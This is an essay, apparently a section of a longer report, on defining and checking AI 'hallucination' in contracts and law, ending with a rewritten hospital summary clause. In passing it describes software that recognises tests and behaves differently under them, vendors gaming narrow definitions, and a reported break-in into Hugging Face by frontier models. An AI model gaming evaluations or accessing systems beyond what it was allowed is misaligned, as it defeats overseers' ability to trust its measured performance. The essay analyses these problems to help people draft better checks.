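Goodhart's law belongs in the last row. A test can do well on the first six rows when the parties sign, then lose its validity because one party starts to aim at it, even if its results remain perfectly repeatable. The distinction between reliability and validity also affects the remedy. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out that if a measure fails on reliability, researchers may be able to keep their account of the concept and build a better instrument. If it fails on validity, the instrument may be sound but suited to measuring something else.

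*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) extends the diagnosis to generative AI with a framework of four levels. For the hospital, the first level is the loose background concept, hallucination. The second is a systematised concept, an explicit statement of what the parties mean, such as "a statement that the patient's record doesn't support". The third is the instrument, here two doctors with a guide, and the fourth is each individual result. An earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024), observes that AI researchers tend to go straight from the first level to the third. Skipping the second level helps explain how two "hallucination rates" can rank the same models in opposite orders, and how two good-faith tests for bias can conflict.

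The sceptical argument makes the same unsupported inference. Premise 4 is true if the test completely defines the term. But if the parties have agreed on a systematised concept, they can replace the two doctors with a better instrument and keep the obligation the same, much as a shop can replace its scales without changing the price of a kilo of apples.

The sceptic can reply that hallucination has no agreed reference like the kilogram weight a laboratory uses to check new scales. If a new instrument halves the vendor's measured error rate, someone has to judge whether it still measures the same concept, and that judgment isn't a repeatable test. The audio example also changes the systematised concept itself, since the parties have to decide whether a recording counts as part of the record. The diagnosis therefore weakens premise 4 without refuting it.

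### Vague standards that courts enforce anyway

Lawyers would dispute premise 1, because courts routinely enforce standards such as "reasonable care" that have no fixed tasks or thresholds. The tribunal in *Moffatt* held Air Canada liable without defining hallucination. Standards like reasonable care are also stable, partly because they don't name a test. Reasonable care requires different habits from the driver of a car than it did from the driver of a horse-drawn carriage, but legislators never had to update the phrase.

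Premise 1 is therefore false as a general claim. A court needs evidence, reasons and usually a route of appeal, but it doesn't need two judges to reach the same result every time. Open texture is also less of a problem for a standard, because when an unusual case comes up, a judge can ask what the term is for.

The premise is still true for people who have to act without a court. An insurer deciding whether this month's score triggers a payment needs an answer within days, as does a developer with 15 days to report an incident. Jake Moffatt bought his tickets in November 2022, and the ruling in his case came in February 2024. A bereaved passenger and an airline could tolerate that delay in a single dispute, but a hospital could not wait that long if it wanted to adjust its fee every month.

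### Emissions and crash tests

One objection to premise 4 is that engineers and regulators in other fields regularly revise their tests but keep the same terms. The best examples come from cars, where most of AI's measurement problems have already arisen.

In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Software that recognises tests is therefore not new, although Volkswagen's engineers designed theirs to do so deliberately. From 2017 the EU supplemented its laboratory tests with measurements on real roads, where software has far fewer signs of a test to recognise.

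The EU kept its laboratory limit for diesel cars at 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. But results vary more on the road, so the European Commission at first let new models emit up to 2.1 times the limit there, or 168 milligrams. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, arguing that the Commission had in effect raised the limit. The EU's General Court agreed in 2018. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2022, but only because the cities weren't entitled to bring the case. So premise 4 is a real legal problem even in a field with decades of practice at revising its tests.

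Crash tests can be revised with less trouble, because each rating belongs to a particular year's test. The Fiat Punto got five stars in 2005 from Euro NCAP, Europe's main crash-rating programme, and none when Euro NCAP tested it again in 2017. The car had hardly changed, but the tests had become much stricter, so nobody had to conclude that the first rating was a mistake.

Revising a test changes the obligation, but the change does little harm if it is made openly, applies only to new products and comes from a body that both sides accept. The hospital and its vendor have no such body unless they appoint one, and either of them could block a revision that would cost it money. The comparison with cars also understates the difficulty for AI, because a car maker sells much the same design for years after a test, while the hospital's software might change several times before the next revision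 of the test.

### Definitions of single events

The best counterexamples to the argument are narrow definitions. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. "Cites a case that does not exist" was easy to check then, and the same check works today on a brief written with any model or by a person without one. A few cases are borderline, such as a real decision cited with a misprinted page number.

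This definition avoids most of the problems that support premise 3. The list of decided cases comes from courts and publishers, so a change of model doesn't affect it. The checker looks at the brief the lawyer filed, so there are no sample questions to leak into training data or for a model to recognise as a test. A developer who optimises for this measure has to make its product cite real cases, which is the rule's purpose.

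Premise 2 is also too broad. Fixed tasks are needed to measure a tendency, such as a hallucination rate, political slant or the ability to work independently for long periods, but not to define an event, because people can judge each event when it happens. NHTSA's 30-second rule for crashes and the thresholds in the EU's banking rules work this way.

As legal tools improve, the remaining errors are more likely to resemble those in *Farris*, where the cases were real but some quotations were false. A definition limited to nonexistent cases would miss all such errors, and a vendor could truthfully report steady progress under it while its tool's other errors got worse. A drafter could add false quotations, which are nearly as easy to check, and then citations that don't support the claim, which take a lawyer's judgment to identify. Each addition brings the definition closer to what people mean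 by hallucination but makes it harder to apply.

Some definitions can be both measurable and stable. The sceptical argument still holds up well for broad terms that describe how a system tends to behave, especially where people must apply them quickly and keep applying them after a test is no longer valid. Drafters can avoid this problem by defining events instead, provided they choose the events that matter. The injury condition in California's SB 53 is measurable and fairly stable, but it doesn't cover the Hugging Face break-in.

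## Ways of drafting definitions that can be updated and checked

Many contract drafters have not yet had to define AI failure because their contracts hardly mention AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) describes a search of more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023. AI-specific terms were rare. Companies mostly file agreements that matter to investors, so other contracts, such as a hospital's software purchase, may look different.

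Shelkey (2026), in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, reports that buyers increasingly obtain performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and a duty to fix poor output, although thresholds take a long time to write and vendors resist some of these terms. According to Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, vendors avoid guaranteeing results and ask for exceptions where the customer supplied bad data, changed the output or misused it. The firm suggests assigning each risk to the party that controls it. The hospital's vendor would then be responsible for an allergy that its software invented, and the hospital for one that its staff never recorded. Assigning risk this way helps decide who pays for an error, but the parties still have to agree on what counts as one.

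A buyer could try to borrow a definition from the law by having the vendor promise to obey all AI laws. But only 17% of vendors commit to full regulatory compliance, according to contract data in Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, and many of the laws leave the important terms open to interpretation.

Drafters who want a definition that they can check and update have five main devices, which they can combine.

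### A named test with a version number

The parties can name a test, fix its version and agree on what happens when a new version appears. The AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents works roughly like this. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new service that combines the certificate with a standard security audit and repeats the technical tests every quarter. A buyer who requires a current certificate doesn't have to renegotiate whenever the tests change. But the certifier then controls part of the vendor's obligations, and could make the tests easier or harder without asking either party.

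The parties could keep more control by running the same model on the old and new versions of a test and moving the pass mark by the difference between its scores. If the model scores 92 on the old version and 84 on the new one, a pass mark of 90 becomes 82. However, another model may give a different result. OpenAI's length adjustment to HealthBench, for example, lowered GPT-5.5's score and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the pass mark would go down if the parties used GPT-5.5 and up if they used GPT-5.6 Sol.

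### A list of events

A contract can list specific events, such as "the summary gives the wrong dose", instead of a category such as "malfunction". California law does this with four kinds of critical safety incident, and EU law does it with numeric thresholds for banks. The conditions attached to each event matter as much as its name. Wharton's *SB 53*, an overview of the California law, lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident but omits the condition that someone must die or be injured. A reader would probably think that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

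Drafters often add a catch-all such as "or any similar failure" to cover events that nobody thought of, but this brings back the vagueness that the list was supposed to remove. One compromise is to give listed and unlisted events different consequences. A listed event could trigger an automatic refund, while an unlisted event of similar seriousness would trigger only an investigation and a duty to discuss adding it to the list.

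### A duty to disclose one's own definition

Lawmakers can let a company choose its definition but require the company to publish it, as Texas did in its settlement with Pieces. California's SB 53 takes a similar approach to safety frameworks. According to a State Assembly analysis, the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

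Disclosure takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to a definition that may turn out to be wrong, but readers have to compare the disclosed figures themselves. Suppose one vendor discloses errors in 0.5% of sentences and another in 8% of summaries. If summaries have 20 sentences and errors occur independently, about 9.5% of the first vendor's summaries contain an error, so its product is slightly worse. A buyer could calculate this only if the vendors also disclosed the length of their summaries and counted the same kinds of errors.

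### Delegation to a standards body or a regular review

Legislators can state a general duty and leave the details to a body that updates them. The EU AI Act does this with harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

Delegating a definition to a standards body works only once that body has written the standard, and companies may strongly influence its content. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells argues that standard-setting falls well short of guaranteeing strong public protections. He describes public buyers who depend on the standards as "rule-takers" because they have to accept technical choices that others made.

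California reviews some of its definitions every year. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the criteria for the review, which include whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered and whether the company can know this before it starts training. Any measurable definition has to pass similar tests.

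There is a good case for reviewing the definition of "frontier model" because it depends on a fixed amount of computing. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that algorithms often double in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations using about 3.5 × 10²⁵, and the law would not cover the new model. Algorithms may now be improving faster than that, which would make the problem worse.

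The review has two gaps. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature still has to pass them. The list also omits "critical safety incident", the definition that failed to cover the first serious break-in by a frontier developer's models.

### A neutral expert

The parties can also define a term loosely and name someone to decide whether an event falls under it. In the best-known AI example, Microsoft's exclusive rights to sell OpenAI's technology were due to end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), so a great deal of money depended on the definition.

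*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the attempts to define AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". In 2024 *The Information* reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Accountants could probably estimate those profits, but the test was a poor measure of AGI, because a company could make $100 billion from a very popular system that fell well short of AGI, or build AGI and give it away.

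In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights by its declaration alone, and the panel could consider evidence that profit figures don't capture. But if the panel had to apply something like the charter's definition, its members would have needed to decide which work is economically valuable and how much of it counts as "most". They would have had to do this once, with very high stakes and no earlier cases to follow.

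The panel apparently never had to decide. Under an amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, and Willison infers that the AGI clause is no longer in force. The companies seem to have solved their definition problem by replacing the event with dates and a cap. This works well when the parties care mainly about money and certainty, but the hospital can't do the same because it cares whether the summaries are right.

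Experts are more useful when they decide many small, similar cases. A doctor who rules on 40 disputed summaries a quarter builds a record that both sides can consult, and no single ruling matters enough for either side to contest.

### Model clauses and the White House accord

Public bodies have published standard wording that buyers can copy. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document that covers risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and audits. Its article on accuracy requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and leaves the specific levels to an annex, which contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." Sanchez-Graells calls the article an "empty shell". He argues that the few buyers with enough expertise to fill in the annexes could have written similar clauses themselves,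 and that the others need a library of worked options.

The clauses on auditing are more useful. The buyer can audit the system once a year, and again after any "substantial modification". The buyer pays for the auditor, and also pays the supplier's reasonable costs unless the audit finds that the supplier has broken its obligations. That gives the supplier some reason to comply and discourages the buyer from ordering audits out of spite.

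The extra audit is triggered by a substantial modification, meaning one that the supplier's original assessment did not plan for and that either changes the system's purpose or affects compliance with the clauses. This trigger is flawed because a buyer often needs an audit to find out whether a model update has affected compliance, so a supplier could refuse the audit on the grounds that nobody has shown that it has. GSA's clause for federal contracts seems better. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that the clause combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests that the buyer runs.

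Six AI companies have also promised to set minimum standards for themselves. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the controls should ensure, among other things, that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. The accord creates no new legal requirements.

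Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company must hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai, whose company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, correctly points out that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires.

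Auditors will be able to check more if the companies write these standards in specific terms. If a standard requires "appropriate controls against unintended access", an auditor can do little more than confirm that some controls exist. If it requires a log entry and a report whenever a model enters an outside system without the owner's consent, the auditor can compare the logs with the reports.

### The hospital's clause, rewritten

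The hospital's original contract promised a "hallucination rate below 1%" and defined nothing. The version below is for summaries of hospital stays.

1. **Software.** The software is the model, instructions, document search and settings in Schedule A, each with a version number.
2. **Record.** The record is every note, letter, test result and recording that the software could use when it wrote a summary. The vendor saves a copy with each summary.
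3. **Errors.** An error is a statement about the patient that the record contradicts or does not support. Leaving out an item that is in the record and on Schedule B is also an error. Schedule B lists allergies, current medicines, tests awaiting results and recommended follow-up. An inference is not an error if the summary labels it as an inference and a competent doctor could draw it from the record.
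4. **Severity.** An error is major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment were nobody to correct it. Any error about a Schedule B item is major. All other errors are minor. Reviewers report them, but they do not count towards the limit.
5. **Rate.** The rate is the number of reviewed summaries with at least one major error, divided by the number of summaries reviewed. Each type of note in Schedule C has its own rate.
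6. **Sample.** After each quarter, an auditor whom both parties appoint draws 400 summaries of each type at random, as the software wrote them.
7. **Reviewers.** Two doctors who work for neither party check each summary against the record. They work separately and do not know which version of the software wrote it. A third doctor decides any disagreement.
8. **Limit.** The vendor promises a rate of at most 3%. It is in breach if a sample of 400 contains 19 or more summaries with a major error.
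9. **Re-test.** The vendor gives 60 days' notice of any change to Schedule A and lets the hospital run the new version during that time. The hospital switches only after the new version passes the same review, on records created after the vendor delivered it. A new type of note must also pass before it joins Schedule C. New reviewers first grade 200 summaries that earlier reviewers have graded.
10. **Remedies and changes.** After a breach, the vendor refunds the quarter's fee, pays for the review and has 30 days to fix the problem. The parties otherwise split the cost of reviews. If they cannot agree on a change to a schedule, the old one stays in force and the hospital may cancel on 90 days' notice.

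Because the count is of summaries instead of sentences, the vendor gains nothing by padding a summary. The vendor still has a reason to keep summaries short, so omitting a Schedule B item counts as an error. Checking against the record is fairer to software than it was to the physicians in Dua and colleagues' study, because the software's only information is the text and audio it receives.

The 3% limit is much stricter than the original 1%, even though the number is higher. If summaries are as long as the notes in Asgari and colleagues' study and errors occur independently, 3% of summaries is equivalent to major errors in about 0.1% of sentences. At GPT-4's rate in that study, 0.65% of sentences, about 17% of summaries would contain a major error. The vendor might reasonably ask for a higher limit or a higher fee.

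Setting the breach at 19 bad summaries allows for chance. Software with a true rate of exactly 3% would average 12 bad summaries in 400, but it would fail 42% of the time if the breach started at 13.

| True rate | Chance that the review finds a breach |
|---|---|
| 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 3% | 4% |
| 4.5% | 44% |
| 6% | 88% |

The hospital pays for this protection of the vendor, since software at 4.5% would pass more often than it failed.

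### Three changes that test the clause

Suppose the vendor replaces the underlying model. The hospital runs the new version in the background on current patients, so the vendor can't have trained on the test records. The auditor shuffles the results into the quarterly sample so the reviewers don't know which version they are grading. If the old version has 10 bad summaries and the new one has 14, the new version passes, and the difference of four could easily be due to chance.

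If the new version has 22, the hospital can refuse it. That right is of little use if the developer is about to retire the old model, because the hospital would have to choose between a worse product and none. The vendor should therefore promise to give notice before the old version becomes unavailable and to keep a fallback running. The developer might also change the model without changing its name, in which case even the vendor may not know that clause 9 applies, though the quarterly review would still catch a large decline.

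Suppose the software also starts summarising recorded telephone consultations, which are short and simple. Its error rate is 4% on hospital stays and 1% on phone calls. If the hospital produced equal numbers of each and counted them together, the rate would be 2.5%, and the vendor would seem to meet the limit without having improved the hospital summaries. Calculating a separate rate for each type of note prevents this.

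In the earlier example, the patient is audibly short of breath. Because clause 2 includes recordings, a statement that the patient is breathless is no longer an error merely because it isn't in a transcript. But reviewers may disagree about whether they are hearing breathlessness or a bad phone line. Schedule B might also need new items, such as advice to call an ambulance if symptoms get worse. The parties have to negotiate those additions because the existing clause doesn't settle whether to include them.

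Suppose two new doctors take over the grading and both wrongly flag the same 2% of acceptable summaries. In a sample of 12 bad summaries and 388 acceptable ones, they would raise about 8 false flags. Together with the 12 bad summaries, that makes about 20, which would put the vendor in breach although the software hadn't changed. The third doctor wouldn't help, because the first two agree.

Having the new doctors regrade 200 old summaries gives some warning of stricter grading, since doctors this strict would add about four flags. But a difference that small could be chance, and the new doctors might have found real errors that their predecessors missed. In that case, making them match the old grades would preserve the mistakes. The auditor has to read the disputed summaries and decide whether the new doctors are stricter than the clause requires or better at applying it.

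The same question would apply to an AI grader. It could check every summary cheaply, but if it missed a third of the major errors, a count of 12 would mean there were really 18. Doctors would still have to review a sample of the summaries it passed.

### What the checking costs

Suppose a doctor needs 15 minutes to check a summary against the record and charges $150 an hour. Two doctors who each review the same 400 summaries would spend 200 hours in total. If they disagreed about 40, the third doctor would add 10 hours, and the review would cost $31,500. Four quarterly reviews would cost $126,000 a year, and re-testing after three updates would bring that to $220,500. If the hospital pays $400,000 a year for the software, checking would add more than half to the price.

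For minor updates, the parties could review 100 summaries, at a cost of about $8,000, and do a full review only if six or more had a major error. Software with a major-error rate of exactly 3%, the limit, would trigger an unnecessary full review about 8% of the time. But software with a 6% rate would pass the smaller check 44% of the time, so it is a poor substitute for a full review when the vendor replaces the whole model.

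Hospitals could also share the work. If ten of them used the same version and each contributed 40 summaries, a full review would cost each hospital about $3,150. The result would be an average for the group, and a hospital with unusually messy records would learn little about its own error rate from its 40 summaries.
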